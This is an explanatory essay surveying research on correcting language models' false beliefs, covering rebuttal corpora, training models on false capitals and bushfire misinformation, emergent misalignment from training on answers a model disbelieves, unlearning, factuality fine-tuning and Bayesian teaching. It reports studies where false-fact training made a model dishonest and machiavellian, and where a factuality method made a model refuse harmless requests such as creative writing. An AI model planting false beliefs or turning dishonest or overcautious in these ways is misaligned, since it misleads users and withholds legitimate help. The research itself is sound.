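The size of the shift depended on how Wu and colleagues presented the reactions, but none of the three presentations eliminated it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 22 points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of a person called Sam, and 11.2, about half the original effect, when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. These reactions expressed beliefs about the self, and a belief in astrology may not spread in the same way. But the result is a reason to be careful with rebuttals that,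 as is common, quote a believer at length ("I checked my horoscope and knew that I should cancel the trip") before explaining the mistake.

### What a well-made rebuttal corpus would contain

For each belief, the developer would start with a fact-checked description of the real world instead of the invented one that Slocum and colleagues use. For astrology, the description would cover what astrologers claim, how researchers tested those claims, and what they found. It would also explain that horoscopes can seem accurate because vague statements fit almost everyone and people remember the predictions that came true. All the documents would follow this description so that they don't contradict one another about the evidence.

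Each sentence would have to be true when read alone. "Astrologers claim that Mars governs aggression" is true, but it still repeats the association, so the documents should use such sentences sparingly and state the evidence in them where possible. If a document needs a long quotation from a believer, the developer could let the model read the quotation without training the model to predict it. The test with the user's message suggests this would help, though nobody has tried it on a large set of rebuttals.

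The documents should vary in purpose as well as wording. Alongside articles about astrology, the corpus could include a hiring guide that ignores star signs, a statistics exercise on birth dates and personality, and a conversation in which someone asks whether to postpone a wedding because Mercury is in retrograde. These would give the model practice using the fact that astrology doesn't work when nobody has asked whether it does.

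The corpus should also include arguments for surprising truths, such as the fact that bacteria can cause stomach ulcers, so that the model does not learn to reject every strange claim. Where the evidence is mixed, the documents should describe it, because a label such as "3% likely" may have no effect.

Rebutting 500 beliefs with 10,000 documents each, at 500 tokens per document, would take 2.5 billion tokens, or 0.025% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. Generating them would cost only about $10,000 at the prices Slocum and colleagues paid for Claude Haiku 3.5. But checking all five million documents would take one person more than 80,000 hours at one minute each, so a developer would have to check the 500 descriptions closely and read only a sample of the documents written from them.

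## What else changes when a particular belief is corrected

Training a model on rebuttals of astrology is of little use if the model rejects astrology when asked but still relies on star signs to shortlist job applicants, or if it forgets some astronomy. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) proposed tests for both problems. If researchers teach a model that vipers are vertebrates, it should conclude that vipers have brains, but its answers about whether vipers are venomous and whether Chile is a country should stay the same. The models of the time, with about 100 million parameters, did poorly. They gave consistent answers to paraphrases of a question less than 70% of the time, and changing one belief often changed logically unrelated ones. Results got much worse when the researchers made several corrections in a row.

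### From a false answer to a wrong decision

Tian and Rizoiu tested whether a model's answer about a fact predicts its decisions that depend on that fact. They continued training eight open-weight models on text that named the wrong capital for some countries, using 1,000 statements per country such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained control models on the same text with the true capitals.

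Each model then answered questions in a guessing game. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model does not see the board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits its answers. The correct answers for any two cities differ on four of the seven questions, so one mistake cannot change the pick. Two models can end up with different cities only if their answers differ.

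| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | Picks false capital in game: control | Picks false capital in game: false training | Picks true capital in game: control | Picks true capital in game: false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
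| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

Training on false capitals changed almost all of the direct answers, but in the game it made the models pick the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. The direct test compares the probabilities of the true and false capitals after words such as "The capital of France is", which closely resemble the training text. The game's questions have a different form, and what the models had learned before this training probably still determined most of their answers.

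The models also made more mistakes than picking the false capital can explain. Gemma picked the true capital 26.4 points less often than its control, but the false one only 10.3 points more often. If some of its answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the rule may pick a third city, a mistake that someone checking only for Berlin would miss.

A model can also pass the direct test and still make worse decisions. After training on 500 false statements per country, the smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which its pick moved from the true capital to the false one. In the control model, the false capital was about a hundred-millionth as probable per token as the true one. After false training it was 86% as probable, so the model passed the test only narrowly.

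Whether a changed belief affects a model's other answers can also depend on whether the model writes out the intermediate steps. Tian and Rizoiu tested a model that had learned that London is the capital of France. When they asked only for the currency used in France's capital, it answered the euro, but when they told it to name the capital first, it wrote London and then the pound sterling. Only four questions passed their checks for a fair comparison, and all four followed this pattern. A false belief that does no harm in short answers could therefore matter more in a model that writes out its reasoning.

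### Restoring the fact

Further training on text without the false statements, the simplest repair, didn't correct the models. In one set of runs, the number of prompts on which they gave the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Removing false statements from later training data may therefore leave a belief in place if the model has already learned it.

In one experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, false statements replaced every true statement about 11 capitals. After further training on the true statements, the models preferred the true capital in 96 to 100% of direct comparisons. But they picked it in only 10.8% of games, slightly less than the 12.5% expected by chance. Control models given the same additional training picked it in 88.4%.

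Tian and Rizoiu conclude that truthful training restores the fact but not the decisions built on it. But their detailed results show that the corrective training broke decisions that the false training had left mostly intact. Before the correction, the falsely trained models still picked the true capital in 81 to 94% of games. Afterward, their answers to the game's questions were almost random. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and to 49.0% of those where it was wrong. They picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards.

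The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they usually do on the web. Correction again restored the direct answers, and accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. Both experiments used one small model and three runs, and the cause of the collapse is unknown. The results still give developers a good reason to test models on tasks that depend on a fact both before and after correcting it.

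### A story that outlives its number

The same researchers also worked with real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police said they had taken legal action against 183 people over the fires and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on text in which these posts made up 1.76% of the tokens, then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. In 15 of 36 answers, the model stated that police had arrested people for arson. It did so in 3 of 36 answers after training on corrected posts and in 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a search for "183" would have missed most of the false reports.

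One experiment tested the number and the description separately, using passages that combined either number with either description. When the passages described arson arrests, 58% of answers falsely reported arrests if the number was the correct 24, and 67% did if it was 183. When the passages gave 183 but correctly described charges, no answers falsely reported arrests. Correcting only the number would therefore not have removed the false claim about arrests.

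The model mostly stopped giving the false figure of 183, but decisions based on its answers did not improve. Early in training, it gave 183 in 22 of 48 replies about how many people had been charged, and by the end in only 3. Tian and Rizoiu checked whether the number in each reply reached 50 and whether it reached 100. The true figure, 24, reaches neither. Wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96, mostly because the model now answered 133. Some of this was general drift, since the model trained on neutral text also ended with 68 wrong results. In a separate test, putting the correct legal distinctions in the prompt removed the false arrests from all 12 answers, although three still gave the wrong number of charges.

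### Training a model on answers it disbelieves

Changing a model's answer without changing the belief behind it may also affect how the model behaves in general. Emergent misalignment is broadly bad behaviour that appears after a model is trained on flawed data from a narrow domain. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, and other researchers have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice. A careful developer would discard such data, but Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowingly Wrong* that harmless falsehoods can have the same effect if the model doesn't believe them.

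Researchers had a model write wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then rewrite them to be more wrong. A second model rated the results, which the researchers sorted into five levels. One answer at the mildest level put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one at the worst level had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

Qwen3.6-27B was fine-tuned on each level of error separately and then given unrelated questions from earlier studies of misalignment. After training on the mildest arithmetic errors, 4% of its answers were misaligned. After training on the worst errors, more than 60% were. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model had found the training answers less believable. Scores on general ability hardly changed.

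After training, the model gave wrong answers in its own words but still assigned the true answer a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this internal inconsistency and suggest that a model becomes misaligned when it learns to assert what it still represents as false. When they measured shifts in the model's internal activity along directions associated with character traits, the largest were towards dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. This resembles the "truthful persona" idea in reverse, in that the model would be learning to write as an author who lies, and such an author may behave badly in other ways too.

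A second experiment came closer to ordinary updating by changing one fact at a time. The 12 facts included Britain's departure from the European Union and Germany's legalisation of cannabis. To measure how much of the original belief remained after training, the researchers compared a truth probe's scores for true and false statements:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / σ

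Here σ is the spread of the scores on unrelated text. A high score means the model still represents the true version as true, even though it now states the false one. Misalignment rose with this score, and the correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on the other.

A model wrote the false answers for each fact under two kinds of instructions. One was to answer incorrectly, on the basis of a stated false claim. The other described a coherent world in which the claim was true, such as one where Britain had voted to remain, and what happened next. These instructions were deleted before training, leaving only the questions and answers. Models trained on answers from the coherent world believed the false fact more deeply than those trained on the other answers, and for 11 of the 12 facts they were less misaligned. A safety filter flagged no more than about 2% of any false-fact dataset,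 compared with at least three-quarters of the openly harmful ones, so it would not have caught the more damaging data.

The evidence for the proposed cause is mostly correlational. Answers that are harder to believe are also more absurd, so a model trained on them may learn to behave like a prankster. Answers written under instructions to be wrong may also carry traces of those instructions. A simple word-counting classifier told the two versions apart 89% of the time, but only 60% of the time on a fact it had not seen, so any general trace was weak. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained only on questions and answers, not on synthetic documents.

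### Whether a true correction carries the same risk

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a true update that contradicts a model's belief looks the same to the model as a false one. They did not test this. They chose facts the model already had right and trained it on false versions, so any risk from true corrections is an inference from their results.

If internal inconsistency is the cause, whether the new claim is true should not matter. Suppose a model firmly believes that sugar makes children hyperactive, and a developer trains it on short answers that deny this. The model may learn to give the denial while still representing the myth as true. It would then be asserting something it represents as false, just like the models in the experiment.

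Most true corrections would probably do less harm. Training data usually contains refutations of a popular myth as well as the myth itself, so a pretrained model is likely to believe the myth less strongly than it believes that Britain left the European Union. A true claim also fits the rest of what the model has learned. The risk would probably be highest for a correction that contradicts nearly everything in the corpus on its subject, such as a finding that has just overturned a scientific consensus.

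The results also suggest that explaining a correction is better than drilling a model in the approved answer, because the coherent accounts caused less misalignment. Researchers could test whether training a model on answers it disbelieves causes misalignment by selecting myths that the model firmly accepts, then training one copy on true answers and another on answers that repeat the myths. If it does, the copy trained on true answers should be more misaligned.

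### Suppressing the beliefs behind wrong answers

In *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025) start from a model's mistakes and try to change the "spurious beliefs" that led to them. In one example, a model had to choose the animal with the best camouflage in the Sahara and picked the gyrfalcon, an Arctic bird. They traced this choice to the belief that gyrfalcons are common in the Middle East and blend in with the desert sand.

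To find such a belief, they give the model the question and its own wrong answer, with a blank between them for the fact that connects the two. A search then looks for the text *b* that maximises

P(b | question) × P(answer | question, b)

The first factor favours text to which the model gives a high probability after the question, and the second favours text that makes the wrong answer likely. They repeat the search with the correct answer to find a belief that supports it. Finally, they adjust the model's weights to make the false belief and the wrong answer less probable, and the true belief and the correct answer more probable. Lowering the probability of chosen text this way is a form of "unlearning".

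The experiments tested the method on three models with about 7 billion parameters and three sets of questions. The table gives accuracy on questions not used for unlearning.

| Model | Question set | Original model | Wrong answers suppressed | False beliefs suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | HotpotQA | 42.9% | 39.6% | 46.2% |
| OLMo | SciQ | 68.9% | 62.0% | 71.4% |
| OLMo | OpenBookQA | 71.7% | 65.8% | 75.4% |
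| Pythia | HotpotQA | 34.3% | 31.4% | 38.5% |
| Pythia | SciQ | 57.3% | 55.0% | 60.2% |
| Pythia | OpenBookQA | 63.5% | 59.3% | 66.0% |
| RedPajama | HotpotQA | 36.5% | 34.1% | 38.5% |
| RedPajama | SciQ | 48.6% | 44.2% | 52.6% |
| RedPajama | OpenBookQA | 64.5% | 61.7% | 68.2% |

Suppressing the beliefs raised accuracy in every case, by 2.0 to 4.2 points. The paper's headline gain of up to 9.6 points is relative to suppressing only the wrong answers, which made the models worse than before. A third method suppressed the training passages that had contributed most to each mistake. It rarely helped and sometimes lowered accuracy, perhaps because those passages were true and useful for other questions.

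On the questions used for unlearning, the method corrected 87 to 94% of the models' mistakes, but the models also began to give wrong answers to 4 to 11% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. The method needs the right answer to every question, so it can't find a false belief that the developer shares.

Niwa and colleagues also searched for the false beliefs in the pretraining text. Only 20 to 32% of the beliefs' wording appeared there, compared with 56 to 80% for paraphrases of real training passages. The researchers infer that models form most of these beliefs by combining other information. If so, removing false sentences from the pretraining text would not prevent those beliefs. But the method used to identify the beliefs produces whatever text best connects a question to a wrong answer, so some of them may be explanations constructed after the fact. The researchers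 did not have people judge whether the beliefs plausibly explained the mistakes.

### How unfamiliar facts disturb familiar ones

Training a model on a true fact can make it less accurate on other facts if the new fact is unfamiliar to it. Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that models fine-tuned on unfamiliar facts began to give wrong answers to questions they had got right before. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* and looked for the cause. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it reliably knew and 8,000 it never got right. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unfamiliar ones. There was no such fall when they left out the unfamiliar facts.

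A model taught new facts may become less accurate on old ones because it learns to answer even when it hasn't learned the answer, because it runs out of room to store facts, or because the new facts interfere with old ones that it represents in a similar way. To tell these explanations apart, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others with random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the names were realistic, but by no more than 4 when they were codes. The model learned both sets completely, so neither a habit of answering nor a lack of room explains the difference well.

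Their account treats a network as a memory that links a list of numbers *k* for each subject to an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece then also pushes the model's answer about Milan towards Greece, by an amount proportional to

η × (k_Bergadena · k_Milan)

where η is the size of the training steps and the product in brackets measures how similar the two lists are. Since Bergadena looks like an Italian city to the network, the push can be large enough to displace Italy. By the same reasoning, a batch of unfamiliar facts about healing crystals might disturb what a model knows about ordinary minerals, though Kaplan and colleagues tested only places.

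A technique called self-distillation reduced the damage. It saves a copy of the model early in fine-tuning and penalises later versions when their probabilities move away from the copy's. The loss on familiar facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. On 15,000 examples of ordinary instructions and answers, self-distillation cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7. A developer who only wants to change a model's style can instead update just its attention layers. This kept the loss below one point, but in the controlled test it also prevented the model from learning new facts, so it would be no use for correcting a belief.

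### Fine-tuning for factual accuracy

Factuality fine-tuning is meant to reduce a model's false statements in general, without targeting any particular belief. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues trained models to prefer the more factual of two answers. In 2024, Lin and colleagues introduced FLAME, which replaces human-written training answers with the model's own, so that fine-tuning does not train the model to state facts it has never learned.

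In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compared FLAME with newer methods on Qwen3 4B. Their preferred method, Recall Rewrite, splits each human-written answer into separate claims and asks the model five questions about each claim, twice each. It keeps a claim if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it. Another model then rewrites the answer without the rejected claims. After fine-tuning the model, the researchers asked it for biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia.

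| Answers used for fine-tuning | Claims supported | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human-written answers | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| The model's own answers (FLAME) | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| The model's own answers, checked against Wikipedia | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Human-written, without claims the model finds improbable | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Human-written, without claims the model cannot recall (Recall Rewrite) | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

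FLAME did not help here, probably because the model's own answers contained errors. The model trained with Recall Rewrite wrote the most accurate biographies, but it declined half the requests for them and produced only half as many supported claims in total. It mostly refused where the ordinary model had made things up, but it also refused some harmless requests, such as creative writing.

Becker and colleagues then varied only the share of familiar claims in the training answers, keeping the number of refusals constant. When all the training claims were familiar, 51.8% of the claims in the biographies were supported, compared with 39.5% when half were familiar and 39.1% when none were. On this test, making half the training claims unfamiliar did about as much harm as making all of them unfamiliar. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites Ghosal and colleagues, who found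 that fine-tuning on widely known facts produced more accurate models than fine-tuning on obscure ones.

Recall Rewrite conflicts with correcting beliefs because it would tend to remove claims the model does not already recall, and a correction is almost by definition such a claim. It could also keep a popular myth from a human-written answer, since the model may recall the myth and the method checks no outside evidence. On TruthfulQA, Recall Rewrite scored 55.5%, only slightly above the 54.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. This kind of training can make a model more careful about obscure people without changing what it believes about vaccines or broken mirrors.

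Many current methods use reinforcement learning, and their results depend heavily on the reward. According to *KARL* (2026), a reward that counts answers only as right or wrong improves accuracy but stops the model from ever declining to answer, so it often fabricates. KARL therefore bases the reward for declining on an estimate of what the model knows. Becker and colleagues also measured published versions of OLMo 3 7B at successive stages of training. The share of supported claims in the biographies it wrote rose from 30.7% after ordinary fine-tuning to 45.7% after training on preferred answers and 51.8% after reinforcement learning. Refusals rose from 9 to 229. Nobody has established whether Recall Rewrite would add anything to these later stages.

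### Losses in unrelated subjects

Tian and Rizoiu also measured how training on a single claim affects a model's general knowledge. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on either the true or a false capital of Spain and, separately, on either the true or a mirrored position of the spleen. The original model scored 77.4% on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. After training about Spain, it scored 73.3% with the true capital and 73.0% with the false one. After training about the spleen, it scored 69.6% with the true position and 69.3% with the mirrored one. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the additional training, so a developer who teaches a model only true statements should expect a similar loss.

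Scores also fell in subjects unrelated to either fact, such as abstract algebra, which dropped by at least ten points in both experiments. Interference between similar names explains Kaplan and colleagues' results, but it does not obviously explain these losses. Part of the loss may come from trouble with the test's format, since the models trained on Spain's capital did no worse than the original when the prompt included five worked examples. Chance also had a large effect, as another run with the true capital scored only 61%. Mixing in ordinary instruction examples did not solve the problem, and the models trained this way on the false statements scored 70.5% and 71.5%.

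A general test can also miss the belief that training changed. Only six MMLU questions mention the spleen, and two of them concern its location. The model that had learned the spleen's mirrored position still answered both correctly, yet it preferred the wrong side on all 12 of the researchers' own test items.

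## Fine-tuning on rational judgments instead of facts

A developer who corrects beliefs one at a time has to write documents about each of them, and the model may still reason badly about subjects that no document covers. The developer could instead train the model on examples of good judgment, each presenting some evidence and the conclusion that a sound reasoner would draw from it. The hope is that the model learns a procedure it can apply to new evidence. To write such examples, the developer needs to know the sound conclusion, which can be calculated mathematically for some problems.

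### Forecasting a series that returns to its average

People who forecast sales or prices often expect a recent rise or fall to continue, a habit called extrapolation bias. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tried to remove this bias from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. They suspect that models learn it from financial journalism and investment forums.

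Their first test used series of numbers from a simple random process. Each value keeps a fixed fraction ρ, the persistence, of the last value's distance from the long-run mean μ, and a random shock ε is added:

x_next = μ + ρ(x_last − μ) + ε

The shocks average zero, so the best forecast leaves them out. If the persistence is 0.4, the mean is 0 and the last value is 10, the best forecast is 0.4 × 10 = 4 for the next value and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for the one after. Someone who extrapolates might say 10, or 12 if the series has been rising. With zero persistence, the best forecast is always the mean.

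The researchers adapted an experiment that Afrouzi and colleagues had run with about 207 people. At each step the model saw the last 40 values and forecast the next two. It therefore forecast each value twice, the second time with one more piece of evidence. The researchers then estimated *b* in

actual value − second forecast = a + b × (second forecast − first forecast)

A negative *b* indicates overreaction. At zero persistence, Qwen's *b* was −0.456, so when the model raised a forecast by 10, its new forecast tended to be about 4.6 too high. The overreaction was weaker at higher persistence, as it is in people.

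Instructions did little to help. Telling the model that it was a sophisticated rational investor left *b* at −0.472. A paragraph that explained extrapolation bias and warned against it brought *b* to −0.438.

Gao, Jiang and Yan then fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 examples, each pairing a history with the best forecasts. On new series with zero persistence, *b* moved to −0.073, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Nor was *b* distinguishable from zero at the other five levels of persistence they tested. The training cost a few hundred dollars.

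The forecasts improved less evenly than *b* suggests. The table compares their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they varied, with the value expected for perfect forecasts. For forecasts *h* steps ahead, that value is ρ^h × 20/√(1 − ρ²), where 20 is the standard deviation of the shocks.

| Persistence | Value forecast | Perfect forecasts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
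| 0 | Next | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
| 0 | One after next | 0 | 21.2 | 12.1 |
| 0.4 | Next | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.4 | One after next | 3.5 | 23.0 | 12.2 |
| 0.8 | Next | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 |
| 0.8 | One after next | 21.3 | 35.2 | 26.5 |

After training, forecasts of the next value varied about as much as they should, but forecasts two steps ahead still varied far too much when persistence was low. At zero persistence, the two-step forecasts also averaged 6.0 instead of 0, up from 3.0 before training. These erratic forecasts make *b* look better because they add random variation to the revisions, unrelated to the model's errors, which pulls *b* towards zero.

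### The stock-return test

In the second test, the model saw an S&P 500 company's last 12 monthly stock returns and forecast the next one. The researchers removed names and dates so that the model could not recall what had happened. Nobody knows the best possible forecast of a stock return, so they trained a new copy of the model on the returns that followed, using data from 2001 to 2011. They tested it on data from 2016 to 2024.

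Before training, each extra percentage point of return last month raised the model's forecast by 0.394 points. After training, it lowered the forecast by 0.120 points. Actual returns in the test period did tend to reverse, but only by 0.048 points for each extra point the month before. The trained model therefore overestimated the reversal, though this error was smaller than its original extrapolation. Its average forecast also became much too optimistic, rising from 1.1% a month, which matched the actual average, to 2.9%, which would compound to about 41% a year.

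The forecasts did become slightly more useful for comparing stocks. Before training, a forecast one point higher was associated with an actual return 0.074 points lower. After training, it was associated with a return 0.136 points higher. If the forecasts were well scaled, the return would be one point higher. The new forecasts explained only about 0.1% of the variation in returns, though stock returns are hard to predict.

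### Whether the correction extends beyond forecasting

These experiments cannot answer that question, because Gao, Jiang and Yan trained a separate model for each test and did not try either model on the other's task. The test series were new, but they had the same mean, shock size and levels of persistence as the training series. The researchers did not measure any other bias. They expected the models to keep their general abilities because they trained only a small set of added weights, but they did not check. There is good reason to check, because Tian and Rizoiu found that training on a single fact lowered scores in unrelated subjects.

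One could test whether the model had learned a general procedure by presenting the same idea in other forms. A footballer who usually scores 10 goals a season and has just scored 30 will probably score fewer next season. A patient whose blood pressure was unusually high at one visit will probably have a lower reading at the next, even without treatment. The second case is directly relevant to unwarranted beliefs because people tend to try a remedy when they feel worst, and then credit it with an improvement that would have happened anyway. A model that applied the idea here would have a reason to distrust testimonials for homeopathy, including those for remedies its training data never mentioned.

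### Bayesian teaching

The training forecasts in the first experiment used the true persistence, which the model could only estimate from 40 values. Qiu and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models to mimic the predictions of an optimal Bayesian model given only the same evidence (*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*; see also the post by van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*).

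A Bayesian reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis. When evidence arrives, it multiplies each probability by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In Qiu and colleagues' task, the hypotheses are about what a traveller wants from a flight. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then learns which one the traveller preferred.

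As a simplified example, suppose that 60% of travellers care only about price, 20% only about stops and 20% only about duration. A traveller chooses a flight that is the cheapest and the only one without stops, but not the fastest. This rules out duration and raises the probability that the traveller cares about price to 0.6/0.8, or 75%. If the next round offers a cheap flight with two stops and an expensive direct one, the Bayesian reasoner recommends the cheap one. But this traveller might care about stops and choose the direct flight.

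The developer could train the model on either the Bayesian recommendation or the traveller's actual choice. The actual choice is the right answer for this traveller, but training on it teaches the model to recommend the direct flight on evidence that favoured the cheap one. With unlimited examples, such cases would average out, because three-quarters of travellers with this history would choose the cheap flight. With a limited number, the Bayesian recommendations show more clearly what the evidence supports.

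*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares models that Qiu and colleagues had trained in these two ways. Both started from Google's Gemma-2 9B. In the final round, the model trained on Bayesian recommendations agreed with the Bayesian reasoner 84% of the time, and the one trained on actual choices agreed 69% of the time. The original model was close to chance, which is 33%. This measure favours the model that learned to imitate the reasoner, but the reasoner is still a sensible standard because nobody can do better on average with the same evidence. The reasoner predicted the traveller's actual choice 81% of the time.

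The model trained on Bayesian recommendations also matched the reasoner's uncertainty more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.30 for the other model. The training examples contained recommendations but no probabilities.

Qiu and colleagues report that the skill generalised to new domains. *Google Research Teaches LLMs to Reason Like Bayesians* (2026), a short summary of the company's own account, names these domains as hotel selection and online shopping. This is more transfer than Gao, Jiang and Yan tested for, but in all of these tasks the model infers someone's tastes from their choices. Tsvilodub and colleagues studied only the flight task and leave open whether their findings hold for less structured problems, or for problems without an exact Bayesian solution. Judging whether a vaccine is safe is such a problem, since the evidence includes rumours as well as trials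 of varying quality.

### What "as Bayesian as their beliefs allow" means

A model can make a bad recommendation because it has misjudged the traveller, or because it has judged the traveller correctly but chosen the wrong flight. To distinguish these two errors, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained probes to read the model's beliefs about the traveller from its internal state, then fed those beliefs into an exact calculation of which flight the traveller would like best.

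| Training signal | Model's own recommendations | Exact calculation from the model's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian recommendations | 84% | 86% |
| Traveller's actual choices | 69% | 78% |

The figures are rates of agreement with the Bayesian reasoner. The exact calculation improved on the first model by only two points, so that model already used its beliefs about as well as possible. Most of its remaining errors came from the beliefs themselves, which is what the title means. The second model lost nine points in going from beliefs to recommendations, so it had learned information about travellers that it did not fully use.

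Another experiment tested whether the beliefs influenced the recommendations. The researchers replaced part of the model's internal state with a pattern typical of, for example, a traveller who likes long flights. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it should not. The model trained on Bayesian recommendations scored 77% on this test, where 50% means the change had no useful effect. The other model scored 52%. When the researchers gave it patterns from the first model, its score rose to 61%, so better beliefs reduced the difference between the models but did not eliminate it.

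The probes find only information that the network stores in a linear form. The model's beliefs could therefore be better than the probes suggest, and if so, the model uses them less well than the title claims.

### Good updating from a bad start

Fine-tuning on the flight task improves a model's beliefs about travellers, but better updating in general does not repair the beliefs a model already has. Suppose that one reasoner starts out 99% sure that homeopathy works and another is 50% sure. A trial then gives a result that is ten times as likely if homeopathy does not work. Both follow Bayes' rule perfectly:

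| | Starts at 99% | Starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| After one trial | 91% | 9% |
| After two independent trials | 50% | 1% |
| After three | 9% | 0.1% |

Enough good evidence eventually leads reasoners with different starting beliefs to agree. But a chatbot rarely sees three independent trials in one conversation, and after only one, a chatbot that started out believing in homeopathy would still tell the user that it works. A reasoner who also believes that drug companies fake their trials may never change its mind. If it thinks a trial's result is equally likely whether or not homeopathy works, Bayes' rule leaves its probability unchanged, so practice at updating would not reveal the mistake.

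Experiments with coin flips suggest that starting beliefs are the larger problem. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested initially favoured heads. Models without instruction training typically gave heads a probability of 60 to 80%, even when the prompt stated a different bias. When the prompt instead listed earlier flips, the models' estimates moved towards the right probability roughly as Bayes' rule requires, with slightly more weight on recent flips. Most of the remaining error came from the models' starting beliefs. Three flips reduced the error considerably, but even a hundred did not eliminate it.

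If a model's beliefs about the world are wrong enough, updating them correctly can even work worse than using a rule of thumb. Apple's *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* reports that models often performed better on tasks when they updated by a learned heuristic than when they followed Bayes' rule exactly. The researchers take this as a sign that the models' probabilities don't describe the world accurately. Exact updating carries these errors into the conclusion, while a heuristic may happen to offset them. A developer who teaches a model to weigh evidence therefore still has to correct the beliefs it starts from.

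### Training for coherence

Another approach trains a model on its own beliefs. It requires no answer key, because the aim is to remove contradictions. An early system, REFLEX, removed contradictions without any training. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) added a program that checked the model's answers against one another.

One question in the REFLEX paper is which animal gives birth to live young, a giraffe or a spider. The model accepted both answers, with more confidence in the spider. REFLEX prompted it for reasons for each answer, then for reasons for those reasons, and checked which of them the model accepted. This produced a network of statements, typically over 350 per question. A solver then looked for the way to make the network consistent with the least total change, giving more weight to beliefs the model held with more confidence.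 Here it rejected the claim about spiders.

On one set of science questions, REFLEX raised consistency from 87.0% to 96.1%, but accuracy only from 79.4% to 79.9%. Results on two other sets were similar. The solver keeps the beliefs that the model holds most strongly, and these can be false. In one case, the model strongly believed that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water. REFLEX therefore made it accept that deltas can always provide fresh water, a claim it had correctly rejected. The repairs also worked on question sets that the researchers had not used to set up the system, but they changed only the answers that passed through it and left the underlying model as inconsistent as before.

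In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson corrected a model's beliefs by changing its weights. In their earlier work, small models learned an artificial language from texts by authors with conflicting rankings, then became more coherent by training on conclusions from their own beliefs. The 2023 paper extended this work by examining what happens when such a model learns something that contradicts a belief shared by every author in its training data.

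Suppose every author agrees that Ana is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cal, and a model then learns that Cal is taller than Ana. It has to give up at least one of its other beliefs. Models that the researchers trained on the new sentence alone accepted it but became badly incoherent. Training on the new sentence together with the model's old beliefs was no better. Violations of the rule that "taller than" carries over from one pair to the next more than quadrupled, and the models became maximally uncertain about everything else.

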